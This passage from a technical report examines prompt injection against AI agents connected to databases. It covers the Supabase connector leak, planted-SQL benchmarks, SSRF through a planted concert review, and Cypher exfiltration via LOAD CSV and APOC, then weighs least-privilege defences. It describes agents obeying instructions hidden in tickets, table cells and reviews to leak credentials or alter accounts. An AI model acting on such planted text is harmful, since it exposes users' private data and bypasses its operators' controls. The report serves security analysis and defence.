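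The read-only account blocked the email change without having to recognise the attack. But neither stored-text attack tried to copy private records out of the database, and a read-only account would still let such an attack read them.

### The Supabase demonstration

In mid-2025, General Analysis, an AI security firm, demonstrated an attack that copied out private records. It targeted a connector for Supabase, which provides PostgreSQL databases to app developers. The connector lets an AI agent query a Supabase project through the Model Context Protocol. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) quotes the firm's report.

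In one scenario, an attacker files a support ticket containing instructions for an AI agent. A developer later asks the agent in Cursor to list the latest tickets. The agent reads the attacker's ticket, queries a private table called `integration_tokens`, which holds credentials for other services, and posts the contents in the ticket as a new message. The attacker then opens the ticket and reads the credentials.

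PostgreSQL's row-level security can restrict which rows each account may see, but it had no effect here because the connector logged in as `service_role`, an account exempt from those rules. The agent that read the attacker's ticket therefore had access to everything in the database, even though the attacker had only an ordinary customer's access.

The agent also needed no email tool or web access to leak the data, because it could write to a part of the database that the attacker could already read. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a system that combines private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. Most attacks of this kind depend on a user having connected several tools that together provide all three, but the Supabase connector provided them by itself.

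Willison points out that Supabase's documentation already recommended a read-only setting, which would have stopped the agent from leaking the credentials by writing them to the ticket. The agent could still have read the credentials, and coding agents often have other tools, such as a terminal or a browser, that could also leak them.

Supabase's formal response, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025), accepted that anyone who connects an agent to a live database without further safeguards risks a leak, and that prompt injection remains the main concern even in read-only mode. It disputed other points, saying that no customer had reported a leak through the connector and that the connector doesn't bypass row-level security, which remains fully enforced. It added that the connector may run with higher privileges, as it did in this case. Both statements can be true, because the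 database enforces the rules only for the accounts they cover, so a customer's credentials could still end up in a stranger's ticket.

Supabase had tried to solve the problem at the model level by wrapping query results in warnings not to follow commands inside them, checking that the attack no longer worked on weaker models, and experimenting with classifiers to detect dangerous content. It reports that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. It now mainly advises never connecting an agent to production data (the live database customers use) and working with a development copy or anonymised records instead. It also recommends approving each tool call by hand, but warns that people tire of doing so.

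The advice is sound, but the people most at risk may not follow it. According to the response, many of Supabase's users build whole applications with AI help and no security team, and they develop directly on the production database because they have no other. Supabase has since started the connector's setup instructions with a recommendation to read its security advice.

General Analysis showed that the attack could work, but Willison's account doesn't indicate how often it did. The evidence on success rates for recent models comes from two studies published in 2026.

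### Planted SQL in data-analysis agents

*Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested agents that answer business questions by writing SQL and Python, reading the results and writing more code. In one example, an analyst asks an agent to reconcile the last quarter's figures. One cell of the table contains a note from an outside supplier asking for the full customer contact list as well, and the agent includes the list in its report.

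They defined 14 attack techniques and had a language model generate 25 attacks for each, using the real table and column names of the databases under test. They finalised all 350 attacks before running any, then tested them on four open-source agents (DeepAnalyze, DataInterpreter, LAMBDA and DB-GPT) and two commercial services (Databricks Genie Code and Google's BigQuery agent). The BigQuery agent can't run Python, so they tested it on only 275. They also ran all 350 on DB-GPT with three other language models, which brought the total across all agents to 3,075 tests.

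One technique plants SQL in a table cell or a column's comment. The agent retrieves it along with the data, and the model includes it in the next query. The success rate ranged from 0% to 48% among the open-source agents, and was 24% on BigQuery and 0% on Databricks. In many of the failed attempts on Databricks, the agent cited a security or product policy it had to follow.

The comparison of language models is more surprising. The tests used the same agent software, sandbox and attacks for each model. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

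| Model inside DB-GPT | Planted SQL | Planted Python or shell commands | Forged claim of wider access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44 | 48 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 48 | 16 | 16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24 | 44 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24 | 68 | 24 |

No model did well in every column. Each figure rests on 25 attacks, so the gap between 48% and 24% is only six attacks. It may be partly chance and is a poor basis for choosing a model. But planted SQL still worked on models released years after those that Pedro and colleagues tested.

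Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it had any unauthorised effect, even one that affected only a single response. They graded severity separately, across six hijacking techniques and 150 attacks per open-source agent. On DB-GPT with its usual model, DeepSeek-V3.2, 59.3% of attacks had no effect and 11.3% reached the container where the agent runs its code, but none escaped to the host machine. On DataInterpreter, 76% had no effect and 9.3% reached the host machine or beyond. DataInterpreter often failed to connect the user's task to the database at all, so the planted text never reached it, and its high share of failed attacks is therefore not a sign of good security.

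Attacks that falsify an answer succeeded much more often than planted SQL on the commercial services. In one technique, the attacker uploads a document with a false rule that contradicts the database, such as how to calculate revenue. Databricks produced a figure within 10% of the attacker's target in 80% of attempts, and BigQuery did so in 84%. This attack resembles the false answer about job postings, and restricting the agent's queries does little against it, because the agent may run only the queries it should and then misinterpret the results.

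Wang and colleagues also studied two problems that a read-only account does not prevent, though in both the attacker is the user, not retrieved text. In the first, a user's request leads the agent to write a query that needs a lot of computation. Such requests made LAMBDA take 46 times as long as normal, on average. In one case it tried to combine every row of one table with every row of another, each with 13.8 million rows, and stopped responding for 30 minutes. In the second, a user works out protected information from several permitted queries. Suppose an agent may reveal the total tax paid by all regions but not any individual's tax, and the North region has only one taxpayer. A user who asks for the total, then for the total without North, can subtract to find that person's tax, and a program that checks queries one at a time would allow both.

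### Did newer models learn to refuse?

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian studied how language models open new routes to old web flaws such as SQL injection. Their experiment covers another, server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send a request to an internal address the attacker can't reach directly. The experiment is still relevant to databases because the attacker needs the model to fill in a tool's argument.

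Researchers built a concert-ticket site whose assistant had one tool, which fetched any web address the model supplied. An administrative interface on the same machine could list and delete users, and only programs on that machine could reach it. In April 2026 the researchers tried four attacks through the chat, ten times each on seven models. Llama 3.3 70B complied in all 40 attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 complied in none, and the other four models fell in between.

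The indirect attack used an instruction planted in a concert review, which the assistant would read when a user asked what people thought of the event. A stricter version of the assistant's prompt listed the permitted addresses and ordered it to refuse all others. This stopped every chat attack. With the stricter prompt, successful attacks through the review fell from five out of ten to none for GPT-oss 120B, but rose from six to ten for Llama. The review included a claim that the list had been extended to include the administrative address, which may be why the list backfired on Llama. When a list exists only as text in the prompt, an attacker can add other text that claims to amend it. The remaining five models resisted the review with either prompt.

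Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried techniques similar to those of Pedro and colleagues on newer models, without success. Plain commands to ignore earlier instructions no longer worked reliably. The researchers did not try to improve the attacks, and they ran all ten attempts in a single conversation, so earlier refusals remained in the context for later attempts. Claude's refusals shrank from long explanations to almost single words as the attempts went on. Ten refusals in one conversation are weaker evidence than ten from separate conversations.

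Both 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2, which resisted the planted review in all ten attempts but followed planted SQL in 12 out of 25. These results don't contradict each other, because the studies differ in their software, attacks and definitions of success. One likely explanation for the gap is that an order to fetch a page of user records looks out of place in a concert review, whereas a fragment of SQL in a column's description can look like advice on how to query that column. If so, training a model to refuse suspicious commands will help least where the attacker's text most resembles the data the agent was sent to read.

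## What can an injected Cypher query do to a graph database?

Once an injected Cypher query reaches the database, the model's training can no longer limit the damage. The damage depends on the database account's permissions, the server's settings and any installed add-ons. It may extend beyond the graph, because Cypher can also send web requests and, on some servers, read and write files.

### Reading more than the question needed

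In the support graph, a query about ticket 4812 can follow the `FILED` relationship back to the customer, then to every other ticket that customer has filed. An injection that adds those two steps to a query about one ticket makes it return the customer's whole ticket history, and the altered query still looks like an ordinary read query.

The attacker doesn't have to know what the graph contains. A SQL query has to name the tables it reads, but a Cypher pattern can omit the label, as in query B. A read query with that pattern returns every node with all its properties. A built-in procedure also lists the labels in use.

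Some companies keep several clients' data in one graph and separate it by label. *Cypher Dynamism*, a post on Neo4j's developer blog, gives the example of a school that shares its student database with other schools and labels each student with the name of their school. The label separates the schools' data only if every query includes it, so an injected query that leaves it out would return students from all of them.

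### Changing and deleting data

Cypher's `CREATE` and `MERGE` clauses add nodes and relationships, while `SET` and `REMOVE` change properties and labels. A small change can be worse than a large one because it can go unnoticed. The job-board attack changed one email address, and an injected `SET` could change the email address on a `Customer` node. Removing the `Customer` label would leave the node in place but hide it from every query that searches by that label. In the schools' database, adding a second school's label to a student would show that student's record to the second school.

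An injected query can also write new instructions into a ticket, and the assistant will read them the next time someone asks about that ticket. One successful injection could add several more this way.

Query B alone can delete the whole graph. The company would notice quickly and could restore a backup, if it had one. Stopping a large deletion halfway might not bring back the data already deleted, because Cypher can split a job into batches and commit each one as it finishes. Neo4j recommends batching for large imports and warns that a later error doesn't undo the earlier batches.

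### Fetching outside addresses with LOAD CSV

The `LOAD CSV` clause imports rows from a file of comma-separated values. According to Neo4j's *LOAD CSV*, the file can be on the database server or at an HTTPS, HTTP or FTP address. Neo4j added support for files in Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud storage between versions 5.19 and 5.24, according to its *Additions, deprecations, removals, and compatibility*.

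A `LOAD CSV` request comes from the database server, which may be able to reach internal addresses that an outsider can't. An attacker could therefore use it for server-side request forgery, the attack that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested on their concert-ticket site.

It can also carry data out, because the URL is an ordinary string that a query can build from values it has just read. An injected query could put a customer's email address into a URL on the attacker's server and request that URL. The attacker would then find the email address in the server's log.

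Query C needed the assistant's email tool to send the customer list outside the company. With `LOAD CSV`, one query can both read the data and send it, so removing the email tool wouldn't prevent the leak. The host software would receive a single call to `run_cypher`. The query receives the response from the attacker's server as rows and can return them to the model, so the response could contain further instructions.

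A ban on changing the graph doesn't stop any of this, because `LOAD CSV` changes nothing by itself. Neo4j controls it through a separate load privilege, introduced in version 5.13 according to an earlier edition of Neo4j's *Load privileges*. According to the current edition, every user has the PUBLIC role, which can load data from any source by default. An administrator can restrict loading to chosen ranges of network addresses. In one of Neo4j's examples, the administrator blocks 127.0.0.1, the address a server uses to reach itself.

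Granting and denying privileges requires Neo4j's Enterprise Edition. A company on the free Community Edition would have to block the server's outgoing connections some other way, such as with a firewall.

### Calling stored procedures

A query can run a stored procedure with the `CALL` clause. Some procedures come with Neo4j, including a group that administers the server and has names starting with `dbms`. Neo4j's *Configuration settings* mentions one that changes the server's default database. APOC, a popular add-on library, supplies many more, and companies can write their own. A procedure is ordinary program code, so what it can do depends on what its developer wrote and on the permissions of the database process.

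According to Neo4j's *Security Guidelines*, APOC's `apoc.load` procedures can read files and its `apoc.export` procedures can write them, once an administrator has enabled file access. These procedures normally follow Neo4j's directory restrictions. If the administrator turns that behaviour off, they can read or write anywhere the operating system allows the database process to, because APOC runs inside that process.

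Other APOC procedures accept a complete Cypher query as text and run it. APOC can sanitize an input that should be a single label, but not an entire query, so Neo4j leaves sanitizing the query to the user.

Procedures normally run with the user's permissions, but an administrator can grant "boosted" execution, which runs a procedure with full permissions. Neo4j warns that boosting a procedure that runs whole queries effectively lets the user run any Cypher. An account that can otherwise only read could then delete the graph.

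The table shows which of these features depend on the server's configuration.

| Action | Setting or privilege | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch an outside address with `LOAD CSV` | Load privilege | Allowed for every user, from any source |
| Read a local file with `LOAD CSV` | `dbms.security.allow_csv_import_from_file_urls` | Neo4j's pages disagree |
| Read files through APOC | `apoc.import.file.enabled` | Off |
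| Write files through APOC | `apoc.export.file.enabled` | Off |
| Load procedures from add-ons | `dbms.security.procedures.allowlist` | Everything in the plugins directory |
| Give procedures access to Neo4j's internal interfaces | `dbms.security.procedures.unrestricted` | None |
| Run a procedure with full permissions | Boosted execution privilege | Users run procedures with their own permissions |

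*Security Guidelines* lists the default setting for local file access as "false", but an older edition of Neo4j's *LOAD CSV* lists it as "true", so administrators should check their own server. Where local file access is allowed, `LOAD CSV` can read only from the import directory unless someone has also changed that restriction.

Neo4j's advice on procedures is also inconsistent. *Securing extensions* recommends loading and unrestricting only the procedures that a company needs. But the example in *Configure plugins* unrestricts all of APOC with a single wildcard, and an administrator could easily copy it.

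### Whole queries and pasted fragments

Injected Cypher can enter a query in two ways. In the support assistant, the model writes the entire query. In other software, the developer writes the query but leaves a gap for one piece, such as a label, and the program pastes in whatever the model supplies. Using the earlier notation, in which π is the model, S its context and T the developer's template:

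```
Whole query:      q = π(S)
Pasted fragment:  q = T(π(S))
```

Pasting a model's fragment into a query is the same flaw as on the careless developer's ticket page, except that the text comes from a model instead of a visitor. This flaw can be fixed, which isn't true when the model writes the whole query. The program can send the fragment separately as a parameter, or reject anything that isn't a known label.

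Fragment flaws are probably easier to overlook, though. A tool called `run_cypher` is an obvious risk, but a reviewer who reads only the definition of a search tool that accepts a list of categories has no reason to think it could delete the graph.

### Why labels were hard to pass as parameters

Cypher parameters have long been able to hold values, such as a name or a ticket number. They couldn't hold labels, as the security firm Varonis describes in *Neo4jection*. Oracle's *Using Identifiers in a Safe Manner* describes the same limitation in PGQL, another graph query language, for the names of graphs, labels and properties.

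The likely reason is that Neo4j plans how to find the nodes before it runs a query, for instance by going straight to those with the label `Ticket`. The planner relies on the query's text at that point. It can make a plan without the ticket number, but it needs the label to choose the right starting point.

Developers who needed a variable label therefore pasted it into the query text. Neo4j's blog post describes the precautions available at the time. Developers could strip dangerous characters from the label, which is easy to get wrong, or compare it with a fixed list, which only works if every label is known in advance. They could also use APOC's helper procedures, but injection was still possible with those.

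Neo4j 5.24 introduced variable labels for the `SET` and `REMOVE` clauses. Version 5.26 extended them to `MATCH`, `CREATE` and `MERGE`, along with variable relationship types. A developer can now write:

```
MATCH (n:$($label))
RETURN n.name
```

If an attacker puts Cypher in `$label`, the database just looks for nodes with a very strange label.

This safer method was slower at first. Neo4j could limit its scan to matching nodes when the label was fixed, but when the label was variable it scanned every node in the graph and discarded those that didn't match. Since version 2025.08 the planner can use an index for variable labels too, although some of these queries may still be slower, according to Neo4j's manual.

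A parameter also doesn't restrict which label the model picks. An assistant following injected instructions could supply `Customer` where the developer expected `Ticket`, and the query would run normally. The program still needs a list of permitted labels to prevent that.

### Four disclosed flaws

Security researchers have reported both kinds of flaw in widely available software. LangChain and its JavaScript version, LangChain.js, both have a component called `GraphCypherQAChain`. A model writes a Cypher query from a question, the component runs the query, and the model answers from the results. Flowise, a drag-and-drop tool for building applications on language models, has a component of the same name. Graphiti is an open-source library that gives agents a searchable memory in a graph database.

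OSV's *CVE-2024-8309* (2024) and NVD's *CVE-2024-7042 Detail* (2024) describe nearly identical flaws and date from the same day in October 2024. The Flowise and Graphiti disclosures followed in 2026. In all four cases, an attacker could read, change or delete data in the graph.

| Software | Cause | Route for the attacker's text | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain, CVE-2024-8309 | The model writes the whole query | "Prompt injection", with no further detail | OSV's entry names no fixed version |
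| LangChain.js, CVE-2024-7042 | The model writes the whole query | "Prompt injection", with no further detail | NVD's entry links to a patch |
| Flowise, CVE-2026-41274 | Most likely the same | Typed directly into the application | Version 3.1.0 |
| Graphiti, CVE-2026-32247 | The program pastes in labels | Direct access to its server, or an assistant that follows injected text | Version 0.28.2 |

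It is unclear from the two LangChain entries whether the attacker typed the injection or planted it in retrieved text. Typing is the more obvious route because the component, like the SQL chain that Pedro and colleagues tested, writes its query before it reads any rows. A poisoned ticket in the graph therefore can't influence that query. Retrieved text could still reach the query through the question, for example if an agent reads a ticket and then uses the chain as a tool.

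Corgea's *Flowise*, a copy of the advisory, describes the published demonstration, in which the tester typed Cypher directly into Flowise in place of a question and received the entire contents of a small test database, including invented social security numbers. Neo4j also returned an error message that repeated some of the typed Cypher, confirming that the text had reached the database. The tester then typed a command to delete everything and got an empty result, which the advisory presents as proof that the nodes were gone, although a count of the remaining nodes would have been better proof.

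The advisory attributes the flaw to a failure to sanitise the user's input. That explanation is doubtful because the setup includes a chat model and the code passes the input to the chain rather than directly to the database. The model most likely copied the typed Cypher into its query. If so, filtering Cypher out of the input wouldn't be enough, since an attacker could ask for the deletion in English. GitLab's *GHSA-28g4-38q8-3cwc* (2026) advises upgrading to version 3.1.0 without explaining what that version changed, so operators should still restrict the database account.

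Graphiti is the clearest case of a pasted fragment. GCVE's *GHSA-GG5M-55JJ-8M5G* (2026) describes a route through retrieved text or any other prompt an attacker can influence:

1. An assistant with access to Graphiti reads the attacker's text.
2. The assistant calls Graphiti's `search_nodes` tool and puts Cypher in the `entity_types` argument, which should contain only labels.
3. Graphiti's server passes the argument to a search filter without checking it.
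4. The filter pastes the supposed labels into a query.
5. The database runs the query with the permissions of Graphiti's connection.

This is a case of within-tool hijacking. The advisory describes the route but doesn't report testing it, so none of the four disclosures documents an attack that began with retrieved text. An assessment in MITRE's *CVE-2026-32247* lists exploitation as "none", but it dates from the day after the advisory appeared, which is too early for it to be good evidence.

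The flaw affected Graphiti when it was used with Neo4j, FalkorDB or Amazon Neptune. It didn't affect Kuzu, because Graphiti already sent labels to that database as parameters. The attack would have failed on Kuzu even if the assistant had followed the injected text and made the tool call.

Version 0.28.2 checks labels when they enter the search filter and again when Graphiti builds the query. It also fixes a narrower flaw in the way Graphiti handled group identifiers in text searches. For anyone who can't upgrade, the advisory recommends keeping Graphiti's tools away from models that process untrusted text and giving its database account as few permissions as possible. The first recommendation would be hard to follow for an assistant whose job is to read strangers' messages. (Two other libraries, Langroid and neo4j-graphrag, have had related flaws, which come up with query checks.)

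### Why one flaw scores both 4.9 and 9.8

Vulnerability databases rate the severity of flaws from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Intruder, a security company that tracks published flaws, lists two scores for CVE-2024-8309 under the same description. The bug-bounty platform huntr, which registered the flaw, scored it 4.9 (medium). The other score is 9.8 (critical).

| | Medium score | Critical score |
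|---|---|---|
| Access the attacker needs | Local | Over a network |
| Difficulty of the attack | High | Low |
| Effect on secrecy, accuracy and availability of data | Low for each | High for each |
| Points for ease of attack | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| Points for impact | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| Total, after rounding up | 4.9 | 9.8 |

Neither score comes with an explanation. The scorers disagreed by 2.5 points on how easy the attack is and by another 2.5 on how much harm it does.

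The disagreement over harm makes sense because LangChain is a library, and the developer who uses it chooses the database account. If the account can read and delete everything in a graph of customer records, the high rating is right. If it can only read a graph of public product information, even the low rating may be too high. The ease of attack also depends on the application. Anyone on the internet can try an injection on a public chatbot, while an internal tool limits direct attacks to staff. Another factor is how readily the model complies, which varied widely in the SQL tests.

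The other flaws' scores depend on similar assumptions. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2504* (2026) scores the Graphiti flaw 8.1, with a high impact on confidentiality and integrity but none on availability, even though it lists deletion of graph data among the consequences. OSV's *CVE-2026-41274* (2026) scores the Flowise flaw 9.3 under a newer version of the scoring formula, so that score isn't directly comparable with the others.

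A company therefore can't tell from a published score how much its own database is at risk. It would have to check what the assistant's database account is allowed to do, which in Neo4j depends largely on the account's roles.

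## What does least privilege require of an agent's tools and database accounts?

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for shared computers. The best known is least privilege, under which every program and every user works with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Another, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object, even when the program has passed an earlier check.

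Least privilege and complete mediation suit agents because neither depends on recognising hostile text. Least privilege limits what an injected call can do. Complete mediation applies that limit to every call, including those the model proposes after reading a ticket written by an attacker. An "always allow" button weakens complete mediation because the host then relies on a decision the user made before the hostile text arrived.

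### Choosing the tools and limiting what they do

An assistant that summarises the morning's tickets for a support worker needs only the ticket search tool. If the host software leaves `run_cypher` and the email tool out of that session, and refuses any call that names them, the attacker's ticket can't make the assistant leak the customer list. The host has to choose the tools before the model reads any tickets, since hostile text could influence a later choice. Choosing in advance is easy for a "summarise" button but much harder for an open chat window, where the worker's next question might need the database.

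Tool lists also tend to grow. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent approved to read a calendar may later gain access to email or payments without anyone deploying new code. They recommend that companies reapprove the agent, or narrow its permissions, whenever someone adds a tool or changes a tool's schema.

The company can also narrow the tools. If workers mostly ask about ticket status, the company could replace `run_cypher` with a tool that takes a ticket number and passes it as a parameter to query A. An injection could then change only the number. The email tool could take the recipient from the ticket the worker has open, so that the model writes only the message. But narrow tools can't answer unanticipated questions, which were the reason for using text-to-Cypher. To answer those, the company has to keep a general query tool and restrict the database account it uses.

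### Whose credentials, and for how long?

The assistant can log in to the database with one shared account or use the rights of whichever worker is asking.

| | One shared account | The worker's own rights |
|---|---|---|
| What an injected query can reach | Everything the assistant needs for any worker | Everything that worker can reach |
| Who appears in the database's records | The assistant | The worker |
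| Main weakness | A junior worker's question can expose data that worker couldn't open | A manager's question runs with a manager's rights |

With a shared account, the attacker doesn't care who asks about his ticket. With personal rights, he would prefer a manager. Personal rights are usually the better choice, but they are still too broad, because a manager who asks for a summary doesn't need the power to delete tickets. Ideally, a call would have only the rights that the worker, the assistant and the task have in common:

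```
R(call) = R(worker) ∩ R(assistant) ∩ R(task)
```

Neo4j's Enterprise Edition partly supports least privilege by letting one account run queries as another, so the host can log in once and take on each worker's rights in turn. A company could create a second, read-only account for each worker, with the same limits on what the worker can see, and have the assistant use that one.

The kind of credential an agent uses limits what the receiving service can check. Surapani and colleagues review six kinds, conclude that none is sufficient alone, and recommend combining several. A fixed API key proves only that the caller has the key. A workload identity proves which program is calling, but not on whose behalf. OAuth, the standard behind many "allow this app to access your account" screens, records that a user delegated access, but its ordinary permissions are broad. For example, `email.send`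 doesn't specify a recipient or a task.

The user's identity can also be lost when one agent hands work to another. The main agent gives a helper a partial description of the task, and the helper calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software. The service can confirm that the software is genuine but can't determine which user started the work. Surapani and colleagues recommend narrowing the rights at each handover, so that a helper asked to summarise a document can't also change it.

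The review also recommends just-in-time credentials, which a service issues for a specific action after checking the user, the policy and the proposed call. The host needs its own identity to request them, so the review keeps that identity separate from the authority to act. Otherwise, the host's first credential would give access to every action the service can authorise.

Giving credentials a short lifetime is most useful against theft. In the support example, the attacker never steals the credential because the host uses it for him, and one that expires after a minute still lasts long enough to run query C. To stop the query, the credential would also have to lack access to customer email addresses.

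### Three accounts in Neo4j

Neo4j assigns privileges to roles and roles to users. Its built-in `reader` role can read the whole graph but can't change it. Administrators can create their own roles with limits by label, relationship type and property, and a denial overrides any grant. The `TRAVERSE` privilege lets a user find nodes and follow relationships, `READ` lets them see properties, and `MATCH` combines the two.

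These commands create a role that can read everything in the support graph except customers' email addresses:

```
CREATE ROLE support_reader;
GRANT ACCESS ON DATABASE support TO support_reader;
GRANT MATCH {*} ON GRAPH support TO support_reader;
DENY READ {email} ON GRAPH support NODES Customer TO support_reader;
```

Under Neo4j's rules, the three queries from the support example would have these results:

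| Query | Administrator | Read-only | Read-only, customer email denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: read the status of ticket 4812 | Returns the status | Returns the status | Returns the status |
| B: delete every node | Deletes the graph | Error | Error |
| C: read every customer's email address | 10,000 addresses | 10,000 addresses | 10,000 empty values |

A read-only account doesn't stop query C. Pedro and colleagues' read-only account left the same gap in PostgreSQL. The third account closes this gap, but Neo4j returns no error message. It treats a property that the user can't read as if it didn't exist, so the model may tell a worker that no customer has an email address on file. The third account can also still read the ticket text, where customers tend to type their email addresses.

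Denying a single property is a denylist. If the company adds phone numbers to its `Customer` nodes next year, the assistant will be able to read them immediately. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the opposite default, with no access unless someone has granted it. To follow that advice, an administrator would start with a new role and replace the last two commands with these:

```
GRANT TRAVERSE ON GRAPH support NODES Customer, Ticket TO support_reader;
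GRANT TRAVERSE ON GRAPH support RELATIONSHIPS FILED TO support_reader;
GRANT READ {name} ON GRAPH support NODES Customer TO support_reader;
GRANT READ {id, status, text} ON GRAPH support NODES Ticket TO support_reader;
```

Even users with this role can send data out of the company through `LOAD CSV`, because they also have the PUBLIC role's default privileges, which include using `LOAD CSV` and running any procedure the server has loaded. The administrator has to take both privileges away from PUBLIC, then grant back by name the few procedures the assistant needs, such as the one that lists labels.

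Most of these controls require the paid edition:

| Control | Community Edition | Enterprise Edition |
|---|---|---|
| Separate user accounts | Yes | Yes |
| Read-only role | No | Yes |
| Limits by label, relationship type or property | No | Yes |
| Limits on which procedures a role can run | No | Yes |
| Limits on which procedures the server loads | Yes | Yes |
| Setting a whole database to read-only | Yes | Yes |

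Every user of the Community Edition has an administrator's rights, so giving the assistant a separate account doesn't restrict it. A company using this edition could copy its tickets to a second server, leave out the email addresses, set that database to read-only and connect the assistant to it. The copy would be slightly out of date, and the company would still have to block the server's outgoing connections.

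### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Permissions that are reasonable one at a time can be dangerous together. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, advises against letting one agent combine access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. Even loading an image or showing the user a link to click can leak data, because a web address can contain it. Willison lists such attacks on products from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and says that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the way data was sent out. He warns that vendors can't do this for users who combine tools from different sources. GitHub's official connector, like Supabase's, provided all three capabilities by itself. It could read public issues that anybody can file, open private code repositories, and publish what it found in a pull request,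 which is a proposed change to the code.

Meta published a broader rule, the Agents Rule of Two, in October 2025. Under this rule, an agent should have no more than two of these three abilities within a session: processing untrustworthy input, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing something or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, through a person's approval or some other reliable check.

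The difference matters for the job-board attack, in which a planted posting led the agent to change another user's email address. The agent didn't have to send any data out, so the attack falls outside the trifecta. The Rule of Two covers it because the agent read a stranger's text, had access to user accounts and could change them. But an agent with only two of these abilities complies with the rule and can still do harm. For example, if an agent reads strangers' tickets and can write to a graph of public product information, an injection could make it delete the graph.

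One objection is that useful agents need all three abilities. A personal blog post, *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, argues that people don't yet appreciate how much the trifecta restricts what agents can be used for. The support assistant is an example, because reading tickets, looking up customers and sending replies make up most of a support worker's job. Human approval would satisfy Meta's rule, but Supabase has warned that people tire of approving calls.

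A company can sometimes keep all three abilities by limiting them to the same person. If the session for a support ticket can read only the records of the customer who filed it, and can reply only to that customer, a successful injection can do little more than send the attacker their own data. Restricting replies alone isn't enough, because the attacker may have filed the ticket. An agent summarising forty customers' tickets needs to read more records, but it doesn't need the email tool. The objection is strongest for general-purpose assistants, whose developers can't know in advance which task will come next.

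### Can the model enforce roles itself?

Because setting up database roles takes work, a developer might instead write the access rules into the prompt and rely on the model to follow them. Two groups of researchers have tested how well this works in text-to-SQL, using ordinary questions and no attacker.

In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) started with Spider and BIRD, two collections of questions with known correct SQL. They gave each of 233 databases four roles. One role could read everything, one only some of the tables, one only certain columns of each table, and one very little. The model had to answer when the role allowed it and refuse otherwise.

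In the one-step version, a single model read the policy and either wrote the query or refused. In the two-step version, one model wrote the query and a second compared it with the policy. The table gives F1 scores for refusals when the prompt contained no worked examples. F1 combines the share of refusals that were correct with the share of forbidden requests that the system refused, and a perfect score is 1.

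| Model | Spider, one step | Spider, two steps | BIRD, one step | BIRD, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.797 | 0.877 | 0.701 | 0.852 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B distilled version) | 0.832 | 0.883 | 0.757 | 0.851 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.713 | 0.871 | 0.633 | 0.839 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.599 | 0.874 | 0.552 | 0.816 |

The second model helped in every case, but not enough to protect a database. On Spider, the two-step GPT-4o-mini system refused 86.2% of forbidden requests, so it let through about one in seven. Longer policies lowered scores. On BIRD, a two-step GPT system scored 0.90 with short policies but 0.69 with long ones. Training Mistral on the Spider policies raised its Spider score to 0.933, but the trained model scored only 0.663 on BIRD.

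*Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei and Yang, 2026) tested newer models and more realistic roles. Each of its 53 databases had five to nine roles. A language model proposed job-specific roles, such as a sales analyst who can see sales but not personnel records, and a program added two or three broader operator roles. Four reviewers checked the model's proposals, and a set of roles needed three votes to pass. Pairing every question with every role produced 21,502 test cases. Some came from a third collection, LiveSQLBench, which also includes requests to change data.

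The model received the question, a description of the database and the role's permissions. A violation was any query that went beyond those permissions, or any query at all when the model should have refused. The table gives violations as a percentage of all questions.

| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6 | 10.5 | 17.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 13.3 |
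| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | 2.1 | 8.8 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9 | 21.2 | 35.3 |
| Snowflake Arctic R1 7B | 48.7 | 65.1 | 82.0 |

Refusal was the correct response in 47% of the Spider cases, 65% of the BIRD cases and 76% of the LiveSQLBench cases. The Snowflake model, which specialises in writing SQL, therefore did about as badly as a model that ignored the policy.

These rates overstate how much data would leak. In an average run of 1,534 BIRD questions, GPT-5-mini committed 194 violations, but in 126 of them it used only columns the role could read. It should have refused those questions, but instead it answered a different question using the data it had. That could mislead the user, but it doesn't expose forbidden data. In 69 cases, or 4.5% of all questions, the query included a real column that the role could not read.

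Fei and Yang also tried leaving the forbidden columns out of the description. This reduced violations for several weaker models, but GPT-5-mini's rate rose from 12.7% to 26.8%, partly because it guessed the hidden columns' names more often. Fine-tuning cut one small model's violations on Spider from 50.4% to 5.6%, but that model then wrongly refused 20.4% of all questions, having refused none before. Worked examples in the prompt had no consistent effect.

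All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. But both groups could decide which requests a role allowed without a language model, using an ordinary program that compared the required tables and columns with the policy. A database can make the same comparison on the query it actually receives, with the same result every time.

Fei and Yang want the model to understand roles, but they don't suggest that it should replace this check. They reason that a rejected query leaves the user without an answer, when the model could have explained the refusal or found a permitted way to answer.

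### Rules about how data flows

Roles can allow or deny access to a column, but some rules depend on how a query uses the column. A school might want to publish average test scores while withholding any average that covers only one or two pupils. Queries for large and tiny groups read the same column, so a column permission can't allow one and block the other.

Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025), in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, propose that databases enforce such rules themselves, which they call data-flow control. Their early version, FlowGuard, looks at which stored rows contributed to each row of the result. Suppose a query joins row a₁ of one table to rows b₁ and b₂ of another, then adds the two combinations together. The origin of the resulting row o is written as:

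```
origin(o) = a₁ × b₁ + a₁ × b₂
```

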